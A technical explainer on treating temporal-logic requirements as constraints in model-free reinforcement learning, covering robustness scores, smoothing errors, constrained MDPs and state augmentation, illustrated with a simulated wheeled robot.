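# Temporal-logic requirements as constraints in model-free policy optimisation

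## The problem: a task reward and a requirement over time

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a numerical reward scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that later attempts score higher. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating requirements on behaviour over time, such as "never enter the loading bay" or "eventually return to the charger". Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known of these languages in 1977 for checking computer programs. Control engineers now use both when a machine must do a job cheaply or quickly while obeying a rule, and they have no reliable mathematical model of how the machine behaves.

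The example throughout is a small wheeled robot that drives on a square floor with coordinates from 0.5 to 4.5 in each direction. It must reach a goal, a disc of radius 0.5 around (4, 4), and must never touch an obstacle, a disc of the same size around (3, 3). It should also use little fuel. The example adapts a simulation from Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, in which the robot had two regions to visit and no obstacle.

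### States, actions, runs and policies

The robot's state s is its position (x, y) and its heading h. Its action a is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, a forward speed v and a turning rate u. In Ikemoto and Ushio's simulation one time step changes the state like this:

x′ = x + 0.1 v cos h + noise
y′ = y + 0.1 v sin h + noise
h′ = h + 0.1 u + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, but it makes the same actions produce a slightly different path each time. A run is a finite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on up to a last step T, which is 100 for this robot. At full speed the robot covers 0.1 units per step. A straight path from the corner (0.5, 0.5) to the edge of the goal would take about 45 steps, but the obstacle lies directly on that path.

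A policy π is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It has adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. Together the policy and the environment fix how likely each run is:

p(run) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

P is the probability of the next state given the present state and action. A model-free method is not given P and does not estimate it. The simulator uses the three equations of motion above, but the learning algorithm has access only to the resulting runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with model-based learning, which first estimates P and then plans with the estimate. Without a model, a learner may need a great many runs to find a good policy.

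The task reward in the example is the fuel term that Ikemoto and Ushio used, r(s, a) = −(v² + u²). Driving straight at full speed costs 1 per step and standing still costs nothing. Training tries to maximise the expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86 at the start. The best policy for this objective alone is to park the robot, so all of its useful behaviour has to come from the requirement.

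### Always, eventually, until

Let d_goal and d_obs be the robot's distances from the centres of the goal and the obstacle. Then "d_goal < 0.5" is true exactly when the robot is in the goal, and "d_obs > 0.5" is true exactly when it is clear of the obstacle. Temporal operators turn these conditions, which describe a single moment, into statements about a run. The usual logical connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies) combine them.

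| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step when | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G φ, or □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G(d_obs > 0.5): never touch the obstacle |
| eventually | F φ, or ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F(d_goal < 0.5): reach the goal |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | (d_obs > 0.5) U (d_goal < 0.5): stay clear until arrival |
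| with a time bound | F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some step between a and b steps from now | F[0,T](d_goal < 0.5): reach the goal within T steps |

"Always" and "until" take time bounds in the same way. The whole specification for the robot is then

φ = F[0,T](d_goal < 0.5) ∧ G[0,T](d_obs > 0.5)

The "until" formula in the table is slightly weaker, because a robot that reaches the goal and then backs into the obstacle still satisfies it. The order of nested operators also matters. F G (d_goal < 0.5) means that the robot eventually enters the goal for good, while G F (d_goal < 0.5) means that it keeps coming back. "Until" is the basic operator, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ" and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

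Papers in this field use three main logics, which differ in their basic facts and in the runs they describe.

Pnueli's original linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions that are either true or false. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write one driving rule as G ¬collision ∧ F destination. They write another as G(intersection → F green), which means that whenever the car enters an intersection, a green light must eventually follow. LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite runs, which suits patrols and other tasks with no end. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* that this suits training less well, because training produces only finite runs. A car that hasn't reached its destination after 100 steps might still reach it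 later, so F destination could still be satisfied.

Signal temporal logic replaces the propositions with inequalities on real-valued signals, such as d_obs > 0.5, and attaches time intervals to the operators. Ikemoto and Ushio chose it for the time bounds. One of their tasks requires that, from every step in the first 900, the robot visit both of its regions within the next 99 steps. Linear temporal logic can express such a deadline only by chaining "next step" operators. The inequalities also make it possible to compute a number called robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

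Signal temporal logic requires time bounds, which can be a problem when a robot has a task to finish but no particular schedule. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) gives the example of putting a beer in the fridge. The designer has to guess how long opening the door should take, and if the guess is too short, the hardware can't complete the task. The paper's truncated linear temporal logic keeps the inequalities and the robustness number, applies to finite runs of any length, and makes time bounds optional. In this logic, the robot's specification is F(d_goal < 0.5) ∧ G(d_obs > 0.5), where F ("eventually") means before the run ends. If every run lasts T steps, this is equivalent to φ above.

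### Why not add the requirement to the reward?

A simpler alternative to temporal logic is to reward the robot for being near the goal and far from the obstacles, but the resulting behaviour depends on how the two terms are weighted. Li, Vasile and Belta used a reward of this kind for comparison, equal to −c₁ times the distance to the goal plus c₂ times the distances to the obstacles. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4, the wheeled robot receives about 5.7 per step at the centre of the goal and about 9.2 in the far corner at (0.5, 0.5), where it spends no fuel. Training would therefore increase the return by teaching the robot to stay in the corner.

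Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use temporal logic to give the reward a guaranteed meaning. Without that guarantee, they argue, a rise in expected return need not represent better satisfaction of the task, a failure known as reward hacking. Designers can tune the weights by trial, but each trial takes time on a physical robot, and tuning gets harder when the steps of a task must happen in order. Their example is using an oven: set the temperature, preheat, open the door, put the dish in, close the door. There is no obvious way for a weighted sum of distances to express that a step must happen only after preheating.

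How much the choice of reward matters depends on the task. In simulations of a three-jointed arm in 2017, Li, Vasile and Belta found that a well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the formula's robustness when the arm had one goal and two obstacles. With three goals to visit in a fixed order, the distance reward did much worse. Robustness has since become a baseline for newer methods. In 2026 Bozkurt and colleagues reported higher satisfaction rates than robustness achieved on long tasks, using rewards built from an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the formula.

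Even with careful weights, an ordinary reward does not fit a requirement about a whole run. The reward depends only on the current state and action, and the return adds the rewards up, so gains at some steps can offset a violation at another. Suppose the robot must never touch the obstacle. It earns 10 for each step in the goal and loses 20 for each step in contact with the obstacle. If touching the obstacle for one step brings it to the goal three steps sooner, it earns an extra 30 and loses 20, so violating the requirement increases its return.

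In the running example, the run can end at the first contact or on arrival, with a reward of 1 for arrival only. Without discounting, the expected return is then exactly the probability of arriving safely. This works because a run that is still going has had no contact so far, so that part of the history needs no separate record. Ikemoto and Ushio's recurring task needs more memory. A robot halfway between the two regions should head for whichever it has not visited lately, but its position and heading don't show which one that is. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, identify two obstacles, that the satisfaction probability is not additive over steps and that it depends on history. Standard algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything relevant to the future.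 According to Bozkurt and colleagues, a reward that breaks this assumption can make learning unstable or even divergent, especially in methods that estimate the value of states. The usual solution is to add the missing memory to the state, which gives an augmented state.

### The constrained Markov decision process

States, actions, transition probabilities, a starting distribution, a reward and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process has a second per-step quantity and a threshold for its expected sum, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, following work by Altman from 1999. When the constraint comes from a specification, that second quantity is a reward on the augmented state whose expected sum, J_φ, stands in for satisfaction of φ. J_φ is the surrogate return, and the problem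 becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_φ(π) ≥ ℓ

where ℓ is the threshold. Zhang and colleagues count violations instead and keep their expected sum below a limit, which only changes the signs. The standard method of solution folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, giving the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ (J_φ(π) − ℓ), to maximise over π and minimise over λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, the maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the two rewards, and the minimisation sets the weight. If the current policy's J_φ is below ℓ, the bracket is negative and a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises and the specification counts for more in the next round of training. If J_φ is above ℓ, λ falls towards zero and fuel counts for more. λ can be read as the amount of extra fuel worth using to gain one more unit of J_φ.

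Kalagarla and colleagues work with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. In that setting, both expected sums are linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, so the order of maximising over policies and minimising over λ does not matter. Those visit counts are not linear in the weights θ of a neural network, so the argument does not carry over to a search over θ.

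The best policy may also have to be random, which is never necessary in an unconstrained problem of this kind. Suppose the wheeled robot can take a detour that satisfies φ in 98% of runs and uses 10 units of fuel, or a shortcut that satisfies it in 82% and uses 6. If the designer requires at least 90%, the detour is the only single route that qualifies. But a robot that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin before each run satisfies φ in 90% of runs and uses only 8 units on average. The constraint applies to the average over runs, so a designer who finds this policy unacceptable needs a stricter threshold or a different kind of constraint.

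### Two meanings of "constrained"

"Constrained optimisation" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse. Li, Ma and Belta write that one can find the best policy by solving a constrained optimisation, yet their problem contains no task reward and no threshold on satisfaction. Robustness is itself the objective: they look for the θ that maximises its expected value. The constraint appears inside their algorithm, temporal logic policy search, which takes each sampled run τ and looks for an altered run τ̄ with higher robustness, subject to

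‖τ̄ − τ‖² < ε

Without that limit, the altered run could jump over the obstacle, and no setting of the wheels would reproduce it. Because the method has no model to test whether a path is drivable, it stays close to a path that the robot has driven. Li, Vasile and Belta similarly limit each policy update by bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions over runs. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Such limits apply only to single updates, so after many updates the policy can end up far from where it began. Fuel use has no effect on the updates unless someone writes it into the formula.

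Kalagarla and colleagues treat the specification as a constraint, so their policy minimises a cost, such as fuel, while keeping the probability of satisfying the specification above a threshold. Ikemoto and Ushio pose the problem the same way for continuous states and actions, and Zhang and colleagues do so for simulated driving. Shah and colleagues describe a robot whose formula covers the waypoints to reach and the obstacles to avoid, and whose reward covers matters like energy use and stable motion.

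A paper's date doesn't show which meaning it uses. The conference paper *MDP optimal control under temporal logic constraints* appeared in 2011, six years before Li, Ma and Belta's. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019), which cites it, went back to treating satisfaction as the objective to maximise. Some algorithms contain both kinds of constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) solves constrained Markov decision processes, which limit expected cost, and also confines each update to a "trust region" around the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes that region as a bound δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies. The cost limit still applies when the robot is deployed, but δ applies only during training.

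## Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

Whether the specification is the objective or the constraint, the learning algorithm needs a number for each run. A yes-or-no result is a poor guide early in training because nearly every run fails and all failures get the same score. Robustness is a numerical score that distinguishes near misses from larger failures. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler defined it for signal temporal logic in 2010, and truncated linear temporal logic uses the same basic rules.

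### From inequalities to a single number

The robustness of a formula φ from step t onwards is written ρ(φ, t). The calculation gives each inequality in φ a margin, the amount by which it holds or fails, and each operator then combines the margins of its operands.

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s_t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
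| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over the steps t′ that the operator covers |
| F φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those steps |
| φ U ψ | the maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over steps t″ before t′ |

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores because both parts have to hold. "Always" is an "and" over time steps, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. An implication φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its score is max(−ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)). Papers define "until" slightly differently. The rule in the table requires φ only before step t′, whereas *STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) also requires it at t′.

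Li, Ma and Belta illustrate the rules with the formula F(s > 5 ∧ s < 10), "eventually between 5 and 10", on the run 11, 6, 7. The margin at each step is the smaller of s − 5 and 10 − s:

s = 11: min(6, −1) = −1
s = 6: min(1, 4) = 1
s = 7: min(2, 3) = 2

"Eventually" takes the largest of these values, so the robustness is 2. The run satisfies the formula, with the largest margin at its last step.

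For the wheeled robot, the specification F(d_goal < 0.5) ∧ G(d_obs > 0.5) gives

ρ = min( max over t of (0.5 − d_goal), min over t of (d_obs − 0.5) )

Suppose the robot gets within 0.2 of the goal's centre and never comes closer than 0.6 to the obstacle's centre. The margins are 0.3 and 0.1, so the robustness is 0.1. Because both margins are distances, the run would still satisfy the specification if noise moved every position on the path by less than 0.1.

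That reading fails when a formula mixes units. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose position must exceed 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and whose battery must exceed 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6, the robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. The usual remedy is to rescale each signal before writing the inequalities. The designer still has to choose weights, but that choice cannot change the sign of the robustness.

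### Only one moment gets a gradient

Many optimisers improve a run using the gradient of the score, which is how much the score changes when each state changes slightly. In the run 11, 6, 7, the robustness is 7 − 5, so raising the last state slightly raises the score by the same amount. Small changes to the other two states have no effect, even if the first moves from 11 to 10.5, closer to the required interval. Each minimum or maximum passes the gradient only to the value that attains it, so in a run of 100 steps only one inequality at one step receives any gradient. Where two values tie, the gradient may not exist.

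With more than one requirement, this can push a run in the wrong direction. Suppose the wheeled robot drives straight for the goal and stops inside the obstacle, 0.3 short of its centre and 1.71 from the centre of the goal. The goal margin is −1.21 and the obstacle margin is −0.2, so the robustness is −1.21. If the robot drives on to the exact centre of the obstacle, the goal margin improves to −0.91, the obstacle margin worsens to −0.5, and the robustness rises to −0.91. The deeper collision gets the better score because the robustness depends only on the smaller margin. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call the general effect the shadowing problem, in which an improvement in one part of an "and" doesn't change the overall robustness unless that part was the unique minimum.

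Some learning algorithms need only the value of the score and can use exact robustness. Others, including temporal logic policy search, also need the score's gradient with respect to the states of the run. The formula alone determines this gradient, so computing it requires no model of the environment.

### Log-sum-exp and its error

The common way to spread the gradient is to replace each maximum and minimum with a smooth function called log-sum-exp:

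softmax_β(x₁, …, x_n) = (1/β) ln( e^{βx₁} + … + e^{βx_n} )
softmin_β(x₁, …, x_n) = −(1/β) ln( e^{−βx₁} + … + e^{−βx_n} )

Here β > 0 is the smoothing parameter. Each entry x_i in the soft maximum receives a share of the gradient proportional to e^{βx_i}. For the margins −1, 1 and 2 with β = 1, the soft maximum is 2.35, while the true maximum is 2, and the shares are about 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. With β = 9, the soft maximum is 2.00001 and the last step receives nearly all of the gradient.

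The size of the error follows from one observation. The sum contains e^{β max} and has n terms, none larger than that, so it lies between e^{β max} and n e^{β max}. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

max ≤ softmax_β ≤ max + ln(n)/β

The upper limit applies when all n entries are equal. The soft minimum lies at or below the true minimum, with an error of the same size. The errors add up in a nested formula, but only the soft maxima can make the score too high.

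Overestimates are the dangerous errors because they can give a violating run a positive score. In their 2017 car simulations, Li, Ma and Belta used β = 9 and runs of 200 steps. The smoothed score for an "eventually" over 200 steps can then be too high by up to ln(200)/9, or about 0.59. A car that stays exactly 0.5 outside its goal for the whole run would score about +0.09. Only a smoothed score above 0.59 proves that the car reached the goal. The wheeled robot's goal has a radius of 0.5, so its margin can't exceed 0.5, but the error over a full run can reach 0.51.

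A larger β reduces both the error and the smoothing. To bring the error over 200 steps down to 0.05, β must be about 106. A step whose margin is only 0.05 below the best then gets 1/200 as much of the gradient as the best step. In the 2017 simulations, larger β gave faster learning and higher final robustness, but the gains shrank as β grew. A common compromise in deep learning, described in *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), is to start with strong smoothing and raise β during training.

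Zheng and colleagues point out that the score remains non-convex after smoothing, so gradient methods can still get stuck. For example, a robot on the left of an obstacle may have to make its score worse before it can try the route on the right.

### Two corrections to the 2017 paper

A small example shows that Li, Ma and Belta's second lemma, which is stronger than the error bound, is false. They claim that once β reaches some large but finite value, any run that maximises the exact robustness also maximises the smoothed one. If that were true, smoothing would do no harm at the end of training.

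Let x be how far the robot shifts its path away from the obstacle, and suppose that each unit of shift adds 1 to the obstacle margin and takes 2 from the goal margin:

M(x) = min(m + x, m − 2x)

The exact maximum is at x = 0, where both margins equal m. The smoothed version is largest where e^{−βx} + e^{2βx} is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2e^{3βx} = 1, and so

x = −ln 2 / (3β)

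This is never zero for a finite β. The true margin at that point is m + x, or m − 0.231/β. With β = 9, that is about 0.026 below m. If the best achievable margin is m = 0.02, the smoothed maximiser therefore violates the specification, although the exact maximiser satisfies it. The soft minimum is also negative at the smoothed maximiser, so it does not falsely indicate that the specification is satisfied.

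The sketched proof fails because it compares the best point with only one other point at a time. For any fixed other point, some β is large enough, but the required β grows without limit as that point approaches x = 0. The argument would work if there were only finitely many runs and a single best one. The paper's third lemma, that the exact and smoothed scores rise in compatible directions for large β, has the same flaw. Between x = −0.231/β and x = 0, the exact score increases with x while the smoothed score decreases.

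The error bound supports a weaker guarantee. The exact robustness of the run with the best smoothed score falls short of the best exact robustness by at most the sum of the bounds ln(n)/β for the nested minima and maxima. In the example, that limit is 0.693/β, three times the actual shortfall.

The other correction concerns a formula that a programmer might copy. Equation 16 of the paper gives the smoothed robustness for "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle". Write g_t and o_t for the goal and obstacle margins at step t. In this notation the printed equation is

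−(1/β) ln Σ_t ( e^{−βg_t} + e^{−βo_t} )

(The goal in the paper is a square, so g_t is itself a soft minimum of the distances to its four sides, but this doesn't affect what follows.) The printed equation takes a single soft minimum over all the goal and obstacle margins. A minimum over time means "always", so the equation scores the formula "always be in the goal and always avoid the obstacle".

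The correct form comes from applying the rules one at a time. "Eventually" needs a soft maximum of the goal margins, G = (1/β) ln Σ_t e^{βg_t}. "Always" needs a soft minimum of the obstacle margins, O = −(1/β) ln Σ_t e^{−βo_t}. "And" needs the soft minimum of the two, −(1/β) ln(e^{−βG} + e^{−βO}). Substituting G and O gives

−(1/β) ln( 1 / Σ_t e^{βg_t} + Σ_t e^{−βo_t} )

According to the paper, the intermediate logarithms and exponentials cancel because β is the same throughout. They do cancel, but where a minimum encloses a maximum, the cancellation leaves a reciprocal that the printed equation omits. The proof of the paper's error bound keeps the exponent that produces this reciprocal. That exponent is a ratio of two values of β with opposite signs.

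In a two-step run with goal margins −3 and 1 and obstacle margins 2 and 2, the vehicle starts outside the goal, ends inside it and stays clear of the obstacle. The exact robustness is min(max(−3, 1), min(2, 2)) = 1.

| Score | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nested form | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Equation 16 as printed | −3.03 | −3.00 |

Under the printed equation, any run that starts outside the goal has a negative score whatever happens afterwards. The published results don't show which version the experiments used, because the learning curves plot exact robustness and a car trained on the printed version might also learn to reach the goal. Training on that version would favour moving every step of the run closer to the goal.

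### Smooth scores that stay on the safe side

A score is called sound if a positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. Log-sum-exp fails this test only because of its maxima, so later work changed those. The simplest repair subtracts the largest possible error, ln(n)/β, from each soft maximum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) instead uses a weighted mean:

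Σ x_i e^{βx_i} / Σ e^{βx_i}

A mean can't exceed the largest entry. The car that stays 0.5 outside its goal now scores −0.5, as it should. On the margins −1, 1 and 2 with β = 1, the weighted mean is 1.64. However, slightly raising the lowest of those margins lowers the score, because it increases the weight on a value well below the mean.

Plain log-sum-exp gave a positive score to a violating run in a simulation from *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), in which a wheeled robot had to stay out of a red disc until it reached a green one. On one path the robot cut 0.015 m into the red disc. The exact robustness was −0.015, but plain log-sum-exp gave +0.024, even though the smoothing limited the error of each operator to 0.1 m. The error came from the "until" operator, which takes a maximum over 21 possible arrival times. The same early violation capped all 21 values at the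 same level, so the soft maximum had close to its largest possible error. An optimiser searching for the path of least effort with a nonnegative smoothed score then returned one that cut 0.058 m into the disc. With the shifted, sound version, the robot stayed 0.045 m outside.

Soundness has a drawback in long runs: the optimiser gets less information about the part of the run that needs fixing. In the same paper, a simulated arm briefly entered a forbidden zone and then waited just outside it. As the run grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the sound log-sum-exp gradient on the moments inside the zone fell from 0.216 to 0.036, because there were thousands of waiting steps with margins only slightly better than the violation's.

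Damera and colleagues propose sparsemax robustness to avoid this. It replaces the maximum of x₁, …, x_n with

max over weights p of ( Σ p_i x_i − (γ/2) Σ p_i² ) + γ/(2n)

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The squared term makes it worthwhile to spread the weight over entries near the top, and entries far below the top get exactly zero. For the margins −1, 1 and 2 with γ = 2, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 1.46. The result is never above the true maximum and never more than γ/2 below it, however long the run. A matching formula covers the minimum. In the arm simulation, the moments inside the zone kept the whole gradient at every length.

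One drawback of the method is that a zero weight doesn't show when a step is about to become critical. Another is that a conservative score rejects some runs that satisfy the formula by a small margin. The zero weights do save computation. In *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) planned motions for two arms up to 27 times faster than with sound log-sum-exp. Both papers optimise paths with a known model of the robot, so they don't show how much a model-free learner would gain.

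### Averages, and a limit on what any score can do

Another family of scores gives credit for every step. Mehdipour and colleagues built theirs, arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, in 2019. They first rescale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. For an "and" whose parts have scores η₁, …, η_m, the rule depends on whether any part fails:

all parts positive: ( (1 + η₁) · … · (1 + η_m) )^{1/m} − 1
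otherwise: the sum of the negative scores, divided by m

"Always" applies this rule over time steps, and "or" and "eventually" use its mirror image. The score always has the same sign as exact robustness. Under "and", two parts scoring 0.2 and 1 give 0.55, while two parts scoring 0.2 each give 0.2. Exact robustness is 0.2 in both cases.

For a formula like "eventually reach the goal", the new score is higher when the robot stays in the goal for longer. This can help against noise. Mehdipour and colleagues computed one fixed sequence of controls for each score and disturbed each sequence with random noise in 100 simulations. The log-sum-exp sequence violated the specification in 58% of them, and the averaged-score sequence in 41%. But the formula doesn't require the robot to stay in the goal, so the score adds a preference that the designer didn't specify.

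Averaging also understates short violations. A collision lasting one step in a 200-step run counts for 1/200 of its depth. Damera and colleagues tested generalised-mean robustness, a 2025 successor from the same group, and found that a positive threshold on the score did not ensure an equal margin in exact robustness. With a threshold of zero, optimised paths ended almost touching the forbidden disc.

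Varnai and Dimarogonas examined the choice of score from the learner's side. They wanted the score of an "and" to rise when any one of several equally bad parts improves, which would cure the shadowing problem. They also proved that no rule A for combining two scores can have all three of the following properties:

- soundness, so that the result changes sign exactly when the formula changes from false to true
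- idempotence, so that two equal scores combine to that same score
- smoothness everywhere

The proof uses the behaviour of A near the point where both scores are zero. Soundness and continuity force A(0, y) = 0 for every positive y, so the slope of A in the y direction is zero at the origin, and by symmetry so is the slope in the other direction. If A is smooth, A(ε, ε) must then be much smaller than ε when ε is small, but idempotence requires it to equal ε. Every score in use lacks at least one of these properties. Log-sum-exp is not idempotent, because it combines two equal scores ρ into ρ − (ln 2)/β. The arithmetic-geometric mean is not continuous at the boundary. With one part at 1 and the other falling towards zero, it approaches 0.41 and then drops to 0.

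The new rule from Varnai and Dimarogonas is smooth except where two parts tie for the minimum. It is a weighted average that favours the parts closest to the minimum, and a parameter ν sets how strongly. With ν = 3, two parts at −1 combine to −1. If one of them improves to −0.5, the result rises to −0.93, so the learner gets credit for partial progress. If that part improves to 5, the result falls back to −1. The rule therefore rewards parts that improve together, and a very good score on one part can't make up for failure on another.

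In 2020 they compared three scores on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions. The learning algorithm could also receive guidance from a hand-designed controller. They trained 25 times in each setting and counted how often it found a feasible solution:

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
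| New rule | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new rule reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than exact robustness when it succeeded, but without guidance it succeeded less often. This result comes from one task. The comparison with the arithmetic-geometric mean may also be unreliable, because Varnai and Dimarogonas print that score with positive parts where the original has negative parts. As printed, a violated "and" could never get a negative score. If the experiments used the printed version, they provide little evidence about the original.

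### Software for computing the score

A program has to evaluate these formulas and their gradients thousands of times during training. STLCG, an earlier library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, works backwards through a run one step at a time. STLCG++, by Kapoor and colleagues, handles all steps at once. To score "eventually, between 1 and 3 steps from now", it copies the sequence of margins into each column of a table, with one column for each starting step. It then blanks out the entries outside each column's time window and takes the maximum of every column simultaneously, which suits graphics processors. Softening the edges of the window also makes the score differentiable with respect to the time bounds, so an optimiser can adjust a deadline along with the path.

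Both libraries assume evenly spaced samples, and their programmers wrote the gradient code by hand or relied on automatic differentiation. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) allowed samples taken at irregular times and proved the gradient correct. They defined the score and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate the code that PyTorch calls. The definition also covers nested temporal operators and "until". As a test, they optimised a medical robot's path from its dock to a cabinet, to a patient's bed and back within 50 seconds. The path satisfied the formula after 500 updates.

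GradSTL smooths with a parameter γ that corresponds to 1/β. Its formal proof shows that the derivative is correct for every γ > 0, but guarantees that a positive score means satisfaction only in the limit as γ goes to zero. At any setting used in training, the score is still log-sum-exp and can be positive on a violating run. The definition also puts the start of the time window into the same minima and maxima as the distances, so the size of the score mixes seconds with metres.

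This suggests training a model-free learner on a smoothed score, while a separate program computes exact robustness on the same runs to check whether they satisfied the specification. The check doesn't need a gradient and takes only a pass through the recorded states.

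## Giving the policy the memory that the formula needs

A program that computes robustness can use a whole recorded run, but a policy has to choose each action during the run. The system's current state often does not contain enough information for that choice.

Ikemoto and Ushio illustrate this with a point that moves along a line. From every step between 0 and 10, it must visit both the stretch from −2.5 to 0 and the stretch from 0 to 2.5 within three steps:

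G[0,10]( F[0,3](−2.5 ≤ x ≤ 0) ∧ F[0,3](0 ≤ x ≤ 2.5) )

Suppose the point is at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, its last visit to the left stretch was three steps ago, and it must return at the next step. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it was on the left only one step ago and can stay at 1.5 for two more steps. A policy that receives only x = 1.5 has to treat both cases alike.

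The right action can also depend on the time remaining. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot at x = 2 that must get beyond x = 3 at some point before step T. Just before the deadline it should head straight there, but at the start it could go somewhere else first.

A policy can get the missing information from a window of past states, from a set of counters or from an automaton.

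### A window of past states

Aksaray and colleagues replace the system's state with its last τ states and call the result a τ-MDP. Their specifications have the form G[0,K] φ or F[0,K] φ, and τ is one more than the horizon of the inner formula φ, which is the number of steps ahead one must look to decide whether φ holds. An inequality has horizon 0, each temporal operator adds its upper time bound, and a conjunction or disjunction takes the larger horizon of its parts. For the point on the line, φ has horizon 3, so τ is 4.

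At each step the oldest state drops out of the window and the newest joins at the end. The next window therefore depends only on the current window and the action, which restores the Markov property. At the start of a run, Aksaray and colleagues fill the empty slots with blanks, while Ikemoto and Ushio use copies of the initial state.

The window is long enough to check φ, but it does not show whether φ held in earlier windows or how much time is left. Aksaray and colleagues need neither, because they reward the policy at every step according to the current window. The sum of these rewards only approximates the satisfaction probability.

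The main problem is size. A system with m states has up to m^τ windows, so a grid of 36 cells with τ = 6 has up to about 2.2 billion. A neural network doesn't need a table of all the windows, but it needs an input for every number in the window. In Ikemoto and Ushio's recurring two-region task, the window covers 100 steps of three numbers each, so the network needs 300 inputs for the window.

### A counter for each sub-formula

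Most of the window is irrelevant to the formula. To check whether the point has visited the left stretch within the last four steps, a program needs only the number of steps since the last visit. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) therefore replaced the window with the current state and one small number, called a flag, for each sub-formula.

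Their printed update rule has the minimum and maximum the wrong way round. If a programmer copied it, the flag for "eventually" would drop to zero one step after a visit, and the flag for "always" would reach its full value after a single good step. Kalagarla and colleagues give working rules, with a whole-number counter f:

| Sub-formula | If φ holds at this step | If φ fails at this step | The last T + 1 steps satisfy the sub-formula when |
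|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,T] φ | set f to T + 1 | lower f by 1, but not below 0 | f > 0 |
| G[0,T] φ | raise f by 1, but not above T + 1 | set f to 0 | f = T + 1 |

"Visited within the last four steps" is F[0,3], so a visit sets the counter to 4. Without another visit, it falls to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. At 1, the visit is still among the last four steps, and at 0 it no longer is. The two histories of the point on the line give different counters:

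| Last four positions | Left counter after each | Right counter at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
| −1.5, −2.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4 |

The augmented state is (1.5, 1, 4) in one case and (1.5, 3, 4) in the other, so the policy can now tell them apart.

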